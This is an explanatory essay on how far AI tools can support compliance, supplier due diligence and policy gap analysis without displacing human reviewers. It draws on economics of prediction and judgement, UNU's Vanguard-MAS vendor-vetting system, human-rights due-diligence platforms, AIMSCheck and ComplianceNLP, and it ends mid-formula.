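# How far AI can be added to compliance and due-diligence work without displacing human judgement

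## What do compliance staff decide, and what would it mean to displace their judgement?

Compliance is the work of keeping an organisation within the law and its own rules. Due diligence is the part of that work in which staff check a supplier, customer or investment for risks before and during a relationship with it. Banks do it before opening accounts, and manufacturers do it before buying parts. The staff read company registers, contracts, news reports and government lists of restricted firms, and then one named person approves or refuses. In many organisations AI now does much of the reading, but the named person is still answerable for the decision.

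The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2023) advises prosecutors investigating a company to ask whether its "gatekeepers", meaning employees with authority to approve, know what misconduct to look for and when to escalate a case to someone more senior. The September 2024 update also advises them to ask whether the company has assessed the risks of the new technology it uses.

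### One supplier file

Suppose a maker of hospital pumps wants to buy circuit boards from Northmoor Circuits, a firm of 140 people it has never dealt with. Both companies are invented. The steps in this example mostly follow a draft guide to checking technology suppliers from the US standards agency NIST (2024). Boyens, McWhite and Calloway (2026) wrote the final version, which NIST (2026) describes as the minimum reasonable research on a potential supplier.

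The reviewer first collects the certificate of incorporation, accounts, an ownership chart and a security questionnaire. NIST suggests checking the government's exclusion lists early, since a match may make the rest of the research unnecessary. Northmoor is on none of them. The reviewer then checks the company's identity and finds that its website and the public register list different head offices. NIST advises checking both government sources and the company's own when records conflict. This is search, plus a small prediction about how likely it is that the two records describe the same firm.

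The next step is to extract the facts that matter, and about 300 pages contain three of them. A foreign state's investment fund owns 22% of Northmoor's parent company, hackers stole customer data from Northmoor four years ago, and a former customer is suing over late deliveries. Comparing these facts with a list of warning signs produces three flags. A flag, too, is a prediction that trouble is more likely here than elsewhere.

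A good search tool and a good forecaster could have done all the work so far, but weighing the flags requires judgement. For example, the reviewer must decide whether a four-year-old breach still counts if Northmoor has since replaced its systems. NIST leaves each organisation to set its own tolerance for the age, frequency and severity of a finding and for what the supplier has done about it, and to decide how much foreign exposure it can accept in a critical supplier. The reviewer has to apply those tolerances, or set them where nobody has written them down, and then decide whether to approve Northmoor, refuse it, escalate the case, or approve it on condition that it never sees the pump designs.

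After approval, the pump maker monitors Northmoor for changes. Watching for news is search, but deciding whether the news is serious enough to reopen the file requires judgement. Judgement here means interpreting the evidence, deciding how much each possible error matters, and choosing what to do.

The two kinds of work are less separate than the order of the steps suggests. Somebody chose which lists to search and how far down the supply chain to look. NIST warns that difficulty and cost rise exponentially with each further tier of suppliers, so where to stop is a judgement about cost. A search tool's settings apply that judgement to every file without showing it.

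### Modules, agents and the counting of errors

Software for this work usually comes in modules (or components) that each do one job, such as searching, extracting facts, scoring or checking. Many modules use a language model, an AI that reads and writes text. An agent is a language model that chooses its own next steps and uses tools such as web search to finish a task. *LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, names planning, memory and tool use as the abilities that distinguish an agent from a model on its own, and gives due diligence as an example of a task that an agent can break into smaller goals. It also describes retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from passages fetched from a document store. If asked who owns Northmoor, a RAG module would fetch the ownership chart and answer from it, and the reviewer could check the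 answer against the same page.

How good is such a tool? Two measures recur, and a small count explains both. Say the pump maker has 1,000 suppliers, of whom 50 have a real problem. The tool flags 80, and 40 of those flags are right. Its precision, the share of flagged items that are real problems, is 40 out of 80, or 50%. Its recall, the share of real problems that it flags, is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Ten bad suppliers sit among the 920 that nobody flagged. (Plain accuracy is a poor guide here. A tool that flagged nothing at all would be right about 950 suppliers in 1,000.)

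If the tool is made more sensitive, so that it flags 200 suppliers and catches 48 of the 50 with problems, recall rises to 96% and precision falls to 24%. Staff must read 120 more files to find eight more problems, or 15 files for each. Recall and precision can't settle whether the extra reading is worthwhile, because neither accounts for the harm from a missed problem or the value of the staff time spent reading.

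### Prediction and judgement

*Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) distinguishes prediction, which assigns probabilities to outcomes, from judgement, which assigns values to their consequences. An earlier paper by the same economists, *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2018), sets out the distinction formally. A decision-maker chooses an action x when the state of the world θ is uncertain, and the payoff is u(x, θ). Prediction sharpens the probabilities of the various θ. The decision-maker must spend time and effort finding out what each action would be worth in each state, whereas textbooks assume that u is already known. The economists call this effort judgement. For example, a bank that suspects a card payment is fraudulent needs to know both the odds of fraud and how bad it would be to refuse an honest customer or pay a thief.

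Suppose approving Northmoor would gain the pump maker €100,000 if the supplier is sound and cost it €900,000 if the supplier is bad, while refusing gains nothing. The tool estimates a 5% chance that Northmoor is bad. Approval then has an expected value of 0.95 × 100,000 − 0.05 × 900,000, or €50,000, so the reviewer should approve. But if the reviewer knows that these boards go into pumps that keep patients alive, and puts the cost of a bad supplier at €4 million, approval has an expected loss of €105,000 at the same 5% chance. Better prediction could reverse the answer again. If further searching brought the chance down to 1%, approval would be worth €59,000. In the 2018 model, prediction and judgement are complements in this way, each making the other more valuable, as long as judgement is not too difficult.

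The weak point is the assumption that only people can judge, which looked safe in 2018. In the podcast interview *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines* (Justified Posteriors), Goldfarb says he did not foresee how quickly language and coding would become prediction problems, and accepts that with enough data a machine can learn to predict judgement too. He sees limits to this, because there may never be enough data, what people want changes, and nobody observes what would have happened under the other choice. The last limit is especially serious in due diligence, since a company that refuses a supplier seldom learns whether the refusal was a mistake. Even so, a current language model can write a competent recommendation on Northmoor, including the weights.

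The distinction survives this in a changed form. If the model supplies the weights, they came from its training, the vendor's instructions, or a policy that the pump maker wrote. Goldfarb advises companies to decide what matters before they choose a vendor, because choosing one delegates to it an understanding of what matters. The effect on staff depends on the type of tool. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) models tools for thinking as substitutes for the skill of carrying out a task, but these tools may or may not complement judgement.

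### The ladder of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the question of how much to automate by function. A machine can gather information, analyse it, recommend a decision or act on one, and designers can automate each function to a different degree. A tool might collect and summarise everything about Northmoor unaided and recommend approval with conditions, but have no power to enter Northmoor in the payment system. The model starts from the observation that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. For example, a reviewer who once read 300 pages now has the different job of reading a two-page summary.

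The most important step on their scale is from level five to level six. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves. At level six, it goes ahead unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that this step changes the person's role in kind, from authorising each action to interrupting a process that otherwise runs by itself. Most compliance sign-offs work like level five. That arrangement sounds safer, but a person who can block everything does not necessarily control everything.

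### Formal and real authority

They need not. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separated formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. Their model has a boss and a subordinate who must choose among projects that look alike until someone investigates. With probability E the boss learns enough to pick her own favourite, which is worth B to her. Otherwise she depends on the subordinate, who is informed with probability e and proposes *his* favourite, worth on average only a fraction α of B to her. Her expected payoff is

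E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E),

where g(E) is the cost of her own investigating. When she is uninformed she accepts his proposal, because on average it beats both doing nothing and picking blindly. The subordinate then has real authority without any formal authority, and he has it in a share (1 − E)·e of all decisions.

Suppose a reviewer is the boss and a tool is the subordinate. If the reviewer fully investigates one file in ten and the tool has a well-founded recommendation in 95% of files, the tool has real authority over 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86%, of decisions, even though the reviewer signs all of them.

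Rubber-stamping is rational in this model. Aghion and Tirole list conditions that encourage it, including overload and urgent deadlines, and mention company directors who must rubber-stamp the annual report because they took no interest in it until it arrived. Each extra unit of investigation by the boss is worth B × (1 − αe), before subtracting the effort it takes. That is 0.64B with a mediocre subordinate, where α and e are both 0.6, but about 0.10B with an excellent one, where both are 0.95. A sensible reviewer therefore gains less from reading the file as the tool improves, and will read less of it.

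The comparison with software has two limits. A tool has no career to advance, so any gap between its recommendations and the organisation's interests must come from elsewhere, such as a vendor's default settings. More seriously, Aghion and Tirole assume that a subordinate who knows nothing admits it. Language models often guess instead, and Liu and colleagues count invented citations among the serious risks of using them in law. Accepting a language model's answer is therefore much riskier than accepting the word of a subordinate who admits ignorance.

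Authority can also shift before any recommendation appears. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) points out that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. If Northmoor's summary lists "approve" and "approve with conditions" but omits the lawsuit, the reviewer chooses freely, but from options that someone or something else selected.

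### A test for displacement

A tool has displaced a reviewer's judgement when the reviewer still signs the decisions but no longer affects them. The test is whether the decisions would be the same if the reviewer were absent.

Where a sign-off is compulsory, "absent" should not be read literally, because removing the reviewer would stop every approval and no compulsory signatory could ever fail the test. The useful comparison replaces the reviewer with a script that signs whatever the tool recommends. If the script would produce the same approvals, refusals and conditions, the reviewer contributes only a signature. A signature shows that the decision passed through a person, which is equally true of a careful reviewer and of one who clicks "approve" 200 times in a morning. Baum and Laux make the same point about the second reviewer, who is necessary to the process but provides no oversight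 of it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is present but lacks the time, evidence or authority to do the job. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) gives the conditions for a real approval: the person can inspect the evidence and the objections to it, ask for further checks, and override or escalate the decision in practice.

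A high rate of agreement between reviewers and a tool does not show that the tool has displaced their judgement. If a tool is wrong about 20 files in 1,000, a careful reviewer might catch 15 of them, which gives an override rate (the share of machine outputs that reviewers change or reject) of 1.5%. A reviewer who clicks "approve" on every file has an override rate of zero. If the tool improves until it is wrong about only one file in 1,000, the two reviewers will have identical or nearly identical records in most months, and both will look like a script that approves everything. They still differ in what they would have done with a bad recommendation. Baum and Laux treat this difference as real, since a vigilant person who lets a sound output pass does not change it but would have stopped a defective one.

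So the test has to cover files that could have arrived as well as those that did. One way to do this is to seed the work with known errors and see whether reviewers catch them. Another is to examine cases where reviewers agreed with the AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations to audit a sample of these cases and to ask reviewers for written reasons whether they agree or disagree.

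A reviewer can pass the test by changing many decisions without improving any, for example by rejecting one file in ten at random. A reviewer who still has some effect can also be subject to automation bias, which is relying too readily on a machine's output, either by following wrong advice or by missing what the machine did not flag. According to *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026), this bias can arise even when a person keeps formal authority.

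The answer also depends on whose judgement we mean. Suppose the head of compliance writes a rule that no supplier with more than 20% foreign state ownership may see pump designs, and the tool applies it to Northmoor while the reviewer just clicks through. The reviewer has exercised no judgement, but the head of compliance has shaped the outcome without opening the file. Baum and Laux count setting such limits in advance as a form of human control, so long as someone inspects the results and revises the rule. But that control extends only to what the rule covers, which doesn't include the lawsuit.

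## How is AI built into a supplier check, and what can it not see?

Every automated supplier check contains rules that somebody wrote in advance about which sources to search, which to trust and how much evidence is enough. Companies that sell these checks usually keep the rules secret. The United Nations University (UNU) publishes the rules of Vanguard-MAS, the multi-agent system (MAS) it built to vet its technology vendors, so an outsider can follow a case from the first question to the verdict and see where a person can affect the outcome. *Vanguard-MAS*, UNU's introduction to the system, gives its purpose as putting the university's vendor risk policy into practice efficiently, and calls human review an integral part of the process.

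### From the first question to the recommendation

Suppose the pump maker wants to store its designs with an online service called Harbourfile, another invented company. An employee enters the product's name, web address and intended use. In its fullest mode, Vanguard-MAS first searches the web for the kinds of data Harbourfile handles and any access keys it holds to other systems. The employee sees the results and then answers questions that a web search can't answer: how important the service is to the company's operations, whether there is a fallback, and whether a failure would make other systems fail too.

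The answers feed a score for what UNU calls product vulnerability exposure, which is how much damage the customer would suffer if the product failed or an attacker got into it, regardless of how likely that is. Data sensitivity and service interruption each make up half of the score. Exposure is low below 0.40 and high from 0.75 upwards. If the pump designs rate 0.8 for sensitivity and the employee's answers produce 0.6 for interruption, the score is 0.70 and exposure is medium. If the employee instead answers that no alternative service exists, and this raises interruption to 0.8, the score is 0.80 and exposure is high. UNU has already chosen the even split, though a company that feared theft far more than downtime might want a different one.

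Search agents then research Harbourfile's capability in parallel across 33 subdomains, including encryption, staff vetting and the vendor's own suppliers. They search only the vendor's website for questions about encryption, only third-party sources for past breaches, and both for security certificates. A language model turns each search result into a short claim with a supporting quotation and a confidence score.

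The software opens every link and rejects pages that no longer exist. If a site blocks automated visitors, it looks for a copy in the Internet Archive. An identity check, added in August 2026, removes findings about things that merely share the vendor's name, such as a website theme. A working link doesn't guarantee that the page supports the finding, because in this mode the software keeps a finding, marked with a warning, even when it cannot find the claim on the page.

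Each subdomain has two or three criteria, and the capability score is the share of criteria that the software can verify. The software searches once more for evidence on some of the criteria it could not verify. A language model then rereads the quotation behind each verified criterion and removes any criterion that the quotation does not support. In a sample log from UNU, the software verified four more criteria through six extra searches, and the model's review removed three of 14. If that review fails for technical reasons, the earlier score stands.

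A risk matrix combines capability with exposure, and the software looks for security controls that might reduce the resulting risk. An agent called the devil's advocate then searches for evidence against the vendor. If Harbourfile has a security certificate, the agent searches for breaches and compliance exceptions, and if the company looks financially sound, the agent searches for layoffs and debt. It also looks for lawsuits, departures of senior staff and published software flaws. Language models can invent lawsuits and breaches, so the software discards any alleged lawsuit or breach unless the search result contains matching keywords.

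Three severe counter-arguments lower the system's rating of the vendor's controls by one level, and six lower it by two. Two severe counter-arguments do not lower the rating, however bad they are.

The last step is a recommendation to engage the vendor, engage it on conditions or stay away. A past breach lowers the recommendation unless the software rates the vendor's response as adequate. Whether Northmoor's four-year-old breach still counted was for the reviewer to judge, but at this step the software supplies an answer.

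| Step | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Suggests subdomains for this type of vendor | Chooses subdomains, search depth and any phases to skip |
| Background | Searches for the data the vendor handles | Reads the findings |
| Exposure | Calculates the level | Answers questions about importance, fallback and knock-on failures, or sets the level directly |
| Capability | Searches, validates sources and scores | Nothing required |
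| Matrix and controls | Sets the initial risk and looks for safeguards | Nothing required |
| Devil's advocate | Searches for contrary evidence and adjusts the risk | Nothing required |
| Recommendation | Writes the verdict and a list of open questions | Reads it, questions the vendor, decides |

After the employee answers the last question, the software needs no further human input to produce its recommendation. In a simpler mode, an analyst decides how much weight to give the devil's advocate's findings, but the fullest mode, which UNU recommends for vendors that hold sensitive data, adjusts for them automatically. UNU's introduction lists team review and approval chains among its future plans, so for now human review happens outside the software.

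UNU keeps a file called CAVEATS.md alongside the code. UNU says the file covers the limits of public evidence, the risk of confusing one company with another, the layers where a language model makes judgements, and what the verdicts mean. UNU concludes that human review remains indispensable. Its documentation describes the mechanism in unusual detail but gives no precision or recall for the verdicts.

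### One more search result

The capability score is simple enough to calculate by hand. It is the number of verified criteria divided by the number assessed, times five. A score below 2.5 counts as low capability and 4.0 or more counts as high, so a vendor needs half of its criteria verified for a medium rating and 80% for a high one.

Say the employee picks three subdomains for Harbourfile, with eight criteria between them. The software verifies six, which gives 6/8 × 5 = 3.75, a medium rating. If it verifies one more, the score is 7/8 × 5 = 4.375 and the rating is high. UNU's matrix turns that rating into a risk level:

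| Vendor capability | Low exposure | Medium exposure | High exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low risk | High risk | High risk |
| Medium | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
| High | Low risk | Low risk | Medium risk |

When exposure is high, the seventh criterion moves Harbourfile from high risk to medium. UNU's introduction pairs high risk with rejection and medium risk with security requirements tailored to the case. Finding or missing a single web page can therefore determine whether Harbourfile is rejected or asked to meet security requirements.

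The eight-criterion case is extreme. A full run has 33 subdomains, with 66 to 99 criteria in total, and each criterion moves the score by only 0.05 to 0.08. One search result then matters only for vendors very near a threshold, and UNU prints a warning on borderline scores. But UNU notes that search results vary from run to run, and repeating the check is cheap. A sample run in the simpler mode cost an estimated 17 US cents. An employee who wanted Harbourfile approved could repeat the check until its score crossed the threshold. The system keeps a history of past runs, but users can delete it.

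In the matrix, the employee's answers affect the risk rating even more than the searches do. If exposure is low, the initial matrix rates every vendor low risk, whatever the 33 searches found. Raising exposure from medium to high has the same effect as lowering capability by one level for a vendor whose capability is rated high or medium. An employee who describes the fallback too optimistically can therefore do more damage than a bad search, and no later step checks that answer, because the information needed to check it is inside the pump maker and not on the web.

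This is a real human contribution, but it comes at the start. The employee decides how serious a failure would be before seeing any evidence on capability. The person who signs off at the end may be someone else who never saw the questions.

### Skipped, missing and contradicted

A supplier report may show no risk because the check found none, because the check failed, or because nobody ran it. Reviewers who can't tell which happened will treat all three as good news. If a user switches off the lawsuit search in UNU's software, the report labels it as skipped and never prints "no risks found". If every search fails, the report opens with a banner attributing the missing information to the failed search. If the software can't verify anything in a subdomain, the report describes this as a lack of published documentation, not a verified weakness.

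The software's wording is better than its arithmetic, which treats a criterion with no evidence the same as one that the evidence contradicts. Both stay in the denominator and add nothing to the numerator. Harbourfile, a hypothetical company, is careful but young and has a thin website, so the software verifies only three of its eight criteria. Its score is 1.875, which makes its capability low and, with medium exposure, its risk high. Someone who reads only the risk level will conclude that Harbourfile is a bad vendor, and will not learn that it has published little unless they also read the individual criteria.

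Skipped subdomains, by contrast, count in neither the numerator nor the denominator. UNU reasons, fairly, that a vendor should not lose marks on a question nobody asked. But skipping a subdomain where the vendor does badly raises its score. If Harbourfile's two failures in the original example are both in one subdomain with two criteria, switching that subdomain off turns 6 out of 8 into 6 out of 6, a perfect 5.0. The report would state the reduced coverage next to the score, so a reader could notice. The software does not assess whether the omission was sensible, which is a matter of judgement.

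UNU offers one practical remedy for missing evidence. The software compiles every criterion it could not verify into a questionnaire that staff can send to the vendor. This gives the reviewer an option besides approving or refusing, although the answers will come from the vendor being checked.

### Should a supplier's own website raise confidence?

Vanguard-MAS adds 0.2 to its confidence in a claim that comes from the vendor's own website, compared with 0.15 for recognised standards bodies and 0.1 for security news. UNU describes the vendor's site as the definitive source. Claims about certificates always need an authoritative source, but the vendor's site counts as one, so an announcement on Harbourfile's own site can validate the claim that it has a security certificate.

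For some questions this is reasonable. If the reviewer wants to know how long Harbourfile promises to keep deleted files, the best source is Harbourfile's published policy, not a reseller's summary. UNU also warns that vendors may not disclose incidents on their own sites, and it pairs searches of those sites with general ones. Its design calls for a flag when a general search finds no independent support for a certificate.

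Supplier checks become unreliable when they treat a policy as evidence of practice. NomoGaia's *Sustainability Software for HRDD* (human rights due diligence), published in 2026, compares nine commercial platforms that score suppliers on human rights. It finds that only one, Sedex, uses field work, in the form of audits. The other eight rely on material such as policies, certificates, questionnaires and media reports. NomoGaia argues that a supplier can score well if it has a human rights policy, training materials and a complaints hotline, even if its workers face retaliation for calling the hotline. A one-paragraph statement against trafficking from 2012 can earn a low risk rating, because the scan detects that a policy exists but doesn't assess its quality.

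The check can also overstate a supplier's risk. An American company operating in Germany may pay well and obey strict labour laws, yet be rated medium or high risk because it has no document called a human rights policy. A small Canadian firm with no website might be rated just as badly. This is the same problem as Harbourfile's thin website, except that UNU at least labels it.

Two of NomoGaia's examples show what a platform can miss. In the first, a user enters a trading company under its corporate office address, in Switzerland for instance, when its mines and refineries are in the Philippines or the Democratic Republic of Congo. The platform rates the company as low risk, and the user may never look at it again. In the second, a platform listed the polysilicon producer Hoshine's sustainability performance as "good" a year after US customs authorities had put the company on a list of sanctioned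 entities.

These failures need different repairs. The Swiss address is accurate but doesn't show where the mining happens, and someone has to know that a trading company with an office in Zurich seldom mines there. The Hoshine rating is harder to excuse, because the listing was public and an automated check of government lists could easily have caught it. NomoGaia can't explain why the platform missed it, because the platform's scoring is proprietary. Better software could prevent that kind of error, but the hotline that workers are afraid to use is a reason to send someone to the factory.

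NomoGaia's report draws on the field experience of the human rights professionals who worked on it and includes no measurements, so its examples show that these errors can happen but not how often. NomoGaia asserts that, without verification, the platforms' evidence does not correlate with outcomes for workers. To establish that, it would have had to compare scores with conditions at a sample of sites, which it did not do. None of the platforms gave feedback on how NomoGaia had classified them. The report's advice to buy the basic package and spend the rest on specialist staff also favours the profession of the people who wrote it.

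In *Practical Guide*, published in June 2025 by Germany's Helpdesk on Business and Human Rights, Streibelt, Heinze and Drewes report on two workshops with civil society groups and companies that use supplier-checking tools. Participants described questionnaires that reduce legal duties to yes/no questions such as "Do you employ children?" A German chocolate importer can truthfully answer no even if children work on the cocoa farms that supply it. Managers usually fill in these forms, so the answers barely reflect workers' views. Some suppliers write policies to improve their score, whether or not they put them into practice. Some users found that a score had changed, for instance after a supplier uploaded a document, without notice or an explanation they could follow.

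Workshops also collect experience rather than measure error rates. But these participants were customers of the tools, with no obvious reason to exaggerate their faults, and many saw the tools' greatest value in risk analysis, the step where they reported these problems. Streibelt and colleagues also cite a warning from the German regulator, BAFA, about "overreliance", in which companies accept a tool's information and take no steps of their own to find risks.

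None of this refutes UNU's extra 0.2, since Vanguard-MAS vets technology vendors and its 33 subdomains do not include working conditions. The bonus suits questions about what a vendor has promised, but it would be a poor rule for questions about what happens in a factory, where the supplier knows the most and has the most to hide. Even vetting technology vendors involves some questions about what they do. A web page stating that Harbourfile encrypts its customers' files describes a practice, yet the normal strategy for that question is to search only Harbourfile's site.

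### Checking a disclosure

For one kind of supplier check, the supplier's own words are the right evidence. Laws in the UK, Australia and Canada require large companies to publish annual statements about what they do to prevent forced labour and other modern slavery. A regulator or campaign group can tell whether a statement covers the required topics just by reading it, but the number of statements makes this difficult. In *AIMSCheck*, Bora, Arodi and colleagues (2025) estimate that companies will publish about 21,000 a year across the three countries, and note that one project took more than eight years to annotate 3,500.

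AIMSCheck is a tool that helps people read company statements. It predicts which of nine topics each sentence addresses, such as the board's approval, the company's structure, its supply chains, or how it judges whether its measures work. It highlights the words that most influenced the prediction. It also tries to sort sentences into actions already taken, promises, and admissions that the company does nothing. A human expert makes the final decision on compliance.

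To test it, Bora and colleagues trained models on Australian statements, then compared their output with an expert's labels on 50 statements each from Australia, the UK and Canada. They report F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). (The tool in the earlier example of 1,000 suppliers, with 50% precision and 80% recall, has an F1 of 0.62.) The best model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, is very small by current standards. It scored 0.74 on the Australian statements, 0.72 on the Canadian and 0.69 on the British. GPT-4o, which was not trained for the task but saw a few worked examples, scored 0.62, 0.61 and 0.57 in the same order. A compressed version of DeepSeek-R1 did worse, at about 0.55, 0.55 and 0.51.

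The models from 2026 are far stronger than any of these, so the scores are a poor guide to what a tool built today could do. Which topics are hard is more likely to stay the same. On Canadian statements, Llama scored 0.95 at finding the board's approval but only 0.53 at finding how the company assesses its own effectiveness, which is perhaps what a reader most wants to know. Topics with a fixed form are easier to find than those that companies tend to describe vaguely. The expert labels used as the answer key are also uncertain. When a second expert independently labelled 140 samples, the two experts' agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

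The two main models also made different mistakes. GPT-4o tended to include vague sentences that did not belong, while Llama left out relevant ones. Omissions are harder for a reviewer to correct. The reviewer can see and reject a vague sentence on the screen, but has to go back to the full statement to find a missing one, which is the work the tool was supposed to save.

Distinguishing promises from actions was also hard, with average F1 scores between 0.58 and 0.68 across the two tasks and two countries. In one statement, a company admitted that it gave its employees no training on forced labour, then said it intended to offer some in future. A tool that labels both sentences "training" identifies the topic but misses the fact that the company provides none.

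*Judging by the Rules* (Xu, Arodi and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, describes a later system meant to make the reviewer's job more manageable. The paper breaks each legal criterion into written rules. Under the Australian law, for example, the company's principal governing body must approve the statement and cannot delegate the approval. The model, which also has 3 billion parameters, gives a yes or no for each sentence and its reasoning under each rule. During training, a second model scored how well that reasoning followed the rules, and the first model learned from the scores.

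It reached an average F1 of 0.64 over nine criteria, ahead of GPT-4o and the full-sized DeepSeek-R1. That is below the 0.74 that AIMSCheck's Llama scored on Australian statements, although the two set-ups differ too much for a strict comparison. The system does, however, give the reviewer reasoning to check against the law. Xu and colleagues cite research showing that a model's written reasoning often doesn't reflect how it reached its answer, and they require the human verifier to check the reasons rule by rule and make the decision. They used the same judging model to train the system and to grade its reasoning, which would be circular on its own, but in a separate study people also preferred the system's outputs.

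### Checking a factory

Even if one of these tools found every sentence about working conditions in Northmoor's statement and matched each one to the right rule, it could not check whether any of them was true. If the statement claims that managers inspect every dormitory twice a year, the tool can establish only that Northmoor made the claim. Somebody has to visit a dormitory, or talk to the people who sleep there, to find out whether the inspections happen.

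NomoGaia points out that under some disclosure laws a company could, in theory, comply by declaring that it made no effort to consider slavery in its supply chain. A tool that accurately checks compliance with such a law would pass a company that does nothing about slavery. Other laws, including the EU's supply-chain directive, require companies to find and prevent harm, so a good disclosure score is at most a starting point for complying with them.

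News reports let a checker look beyond the supplier's own account. Wang, Montabon and Rozier (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Feature Extraction for Identifying Forced Labor in Supply Chains*, gathered more than 340 articles from 2016 to 2024 and extracted 125 incidents of forced labour by hand. For each incident they recorded up to 25 features, such as the product, the country, and whether the employer provided housing. They also designed an automated version in which GPT-4, now an old model, answers a tree of questions about an article. The first question is whether the article mentions forced labour. If the answer is no, every later question scores zero. Otherwise the model continues, and the article's relevance is the share of questions answered yes.

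The method is meant to find combinations of features that signal forced labour before anyone reports it. In earlier work on synthetic data, it produced a plausible rule that flags a product if it crosses a border and either the country or the product is high-risk. That rule would have missed one of the real incidents, in which US prosecutors indicted 24 people for forcing trafficked workers from Mexico and Central America to pick onions in Georgia, because Wang and colleagues coded both the country and the product as not high-risk.

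Wang and colleagues give no accuracy score for the automated method. All 125 incidents are cases of forced labour, and without a set of innocent suppliers nobody can say how often a pattern would wrongly flag one. The collection also includes only cases that the press reported. The researchers had wanted to record how often a company moved its premises, since frequent moves might mean it was hiding something, but they dropped the feature because news articles never contained this information. It may still be a good warning sign, but a system that learns from the news cannot use it.

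So extra searching will not always help. When Vanguard-MAS runs another query for an unverified criterion, there is a fair chance that the page it needs exists, but there may be no page showing whether a recruiter has taken workers' passports. Streibelt and colleagues say that tools often cover areas such as small-scale mining, agricultural field labour and home-based work badly. They add that many tools concentrate on direct suppliers, although the worst risks often lie further down the chain.

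A reviewer who reads only the tool's report on such a supplier has the same evidence as the tool. They may interpret it better, but they can't correct for what is missing, and when all the evidence is self-reported they have little basis for disagreeing with the recommendation. Their judgement starts to make a difference when they can get information elsewhere. For example, a buyer who has worked in metals will ask the Swiss trading company where its ore comes from.

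In the Helpdesk's guidance, Streibelt and colleagues advise companies to define their own risk analysis, including the decisions that will depend on it, before examining what a tool's data and scoring can contribute. Companies should then identify the gaps and fill them with other measures, such as questionnaires tailored to a particular high-risk supplier, site visits, and conversations with trade unions and NGOs. In the guidance's view, tools must not replace human judgement, especially about which risks are most serious. The order matters because a company that starts with the tool tends to adopt the tool's questions. Streibelt and colleagues describe one consequence, in which software sends the standard questionnaire to every payee in a company's accounts, which can include the local tax office.

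Streibelt and colleagues caution that site audits announced in advance reveal only so much, because the supplier has time to prepare. Technology can supply some evidence from outside the supplier's control. UN Global Compact's *Leveraging Technological Solutions for Human Rights Due Diligence* lists satellite monitoring and "worker voice" platforms, through which employees can report on their own conditions, among the available tools. Satellites cannot show whether wages are being withheld. Worker platforms can bring such problems to light, but NomoGaia warns that employers can use the same technology to watch workers and punish those who speak, and that only people can identify and reduce that risk. NGOs told the Helpdesk that many workers also lack the devices, the language or the trust to take part. The guide therefore suggests combining digital channels with face-to-face ones, and working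 through local unions and organisations workers already know.

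## How is AI used to revise internal policies when the rules change?

The tolerances that a reviewer applies to a supplier file come from the company's own policies, which have to follow the law, and the law changes often. *ComplianceNLP* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 regulatory events across 190 countries in 2022. Few concern any one company, but somebody has to find those that do, compare them with current policies, and rewrite any policy that no longer complies. Compliance staff call the comparison gap analysis, and researchers have automated it much further than the rewriting.

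### From a new rule to a new clause

Suppose a medical device law gains this sentence: "A manufacturer shall reassess each critical supplier at least once every 12 months, and without delay after becoming aware of a security incident at that supplier." Clause 6.2 of the pump maker's policy reads, "Procurement reviews the risk ratings of key suppliers periodically."

Software that monitors official publications detects the amendment overnight. An extraction module then breaks the sentence into fields: who has the duty, how binding it is ("shall"), what they must do, under what condition, and which article imposes it. The sentence contains two duties, one tied to the calendar and one to an incident, and if the module records only the first, the second will be missing from every later step. A matching module compares each duty with the company's policies and finds clause 6.2, although the clause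 uses "key" where the law uses "critical". A language model classifies the result as a partial gap, because the policy requires reviews but sets no interval and doesn't mention incidents.

The model then drafts a replacement: "Procurement reassesses every critical supplier at least once every 12 months, and within five working days of learning of a security incident at that supplier." The head of compliance approves the draft, amends it or sends it back.

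This draft answers questions that the law left open, even though it reads like a restatement of the law. "Five working days" is one interpretation of "without delay". "Critical" must also be interpreted. The pump maker's list of 40 key suppliers ranks them by spending, so it leaves out Northmoor, whose boards are cheap but go into every pump. The law also leaves open whether the company becomes aware of a breach when its monitoring tool logs a news story or when an employee reads it.

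Even after the lawyers have settled on a reading of the rules, the company must decide how far to go beyond the minimum, which depends on its appetite for risk. If one reassessment takes six hours, reassessing 40 critical suppliers once a year takes 240 hours, and reassessing 120 takes 720. With a 24-hour deadline after an incident, staff would catch a compromised part sooner, but anyone who missed the deadline would be breaking the company's own policy. A model can fill in any of these numbers, and a busy approver may not notice that it has.

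### How ComplianceNLP finds gaps

ComplianceNLP, which Guo and colleagues described in April 2026, is one of the few such systems with results from inside a working institution. It covers the rules of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the EU's MiFID II rules on investment services, and the Basel III standards on bank capital and liquidity. These three sources produce roughly half of each year's regulatory updates.

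Its first component is a RAG pipeline that searches both the text of the law and a map of 12,847 provisions, with links that record which provision amends, replaces or refers to another. In one example, a Basel III amendment on which central bank reserves count as liquid assets depended on an older Basel document and an article of EU law. A search by similarity of meaning ranked the older document seventh, so the system would not have read it, because it reads only the top five results. Using the links moved that document up to second place and added the EU article, which the search had missed.

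The second component extracts obligations. A small language model trained on legal text marks the people and amounts in a sentence, classifies the sentence as an obligation, permission, prohibition or recommendation, and identifies the other provisions it refers to.

The third component compares each obligation *o* with every policy clause *p* and calculates an alignment score,

a(o, p) = similarity(o, p) × type match(o, p).

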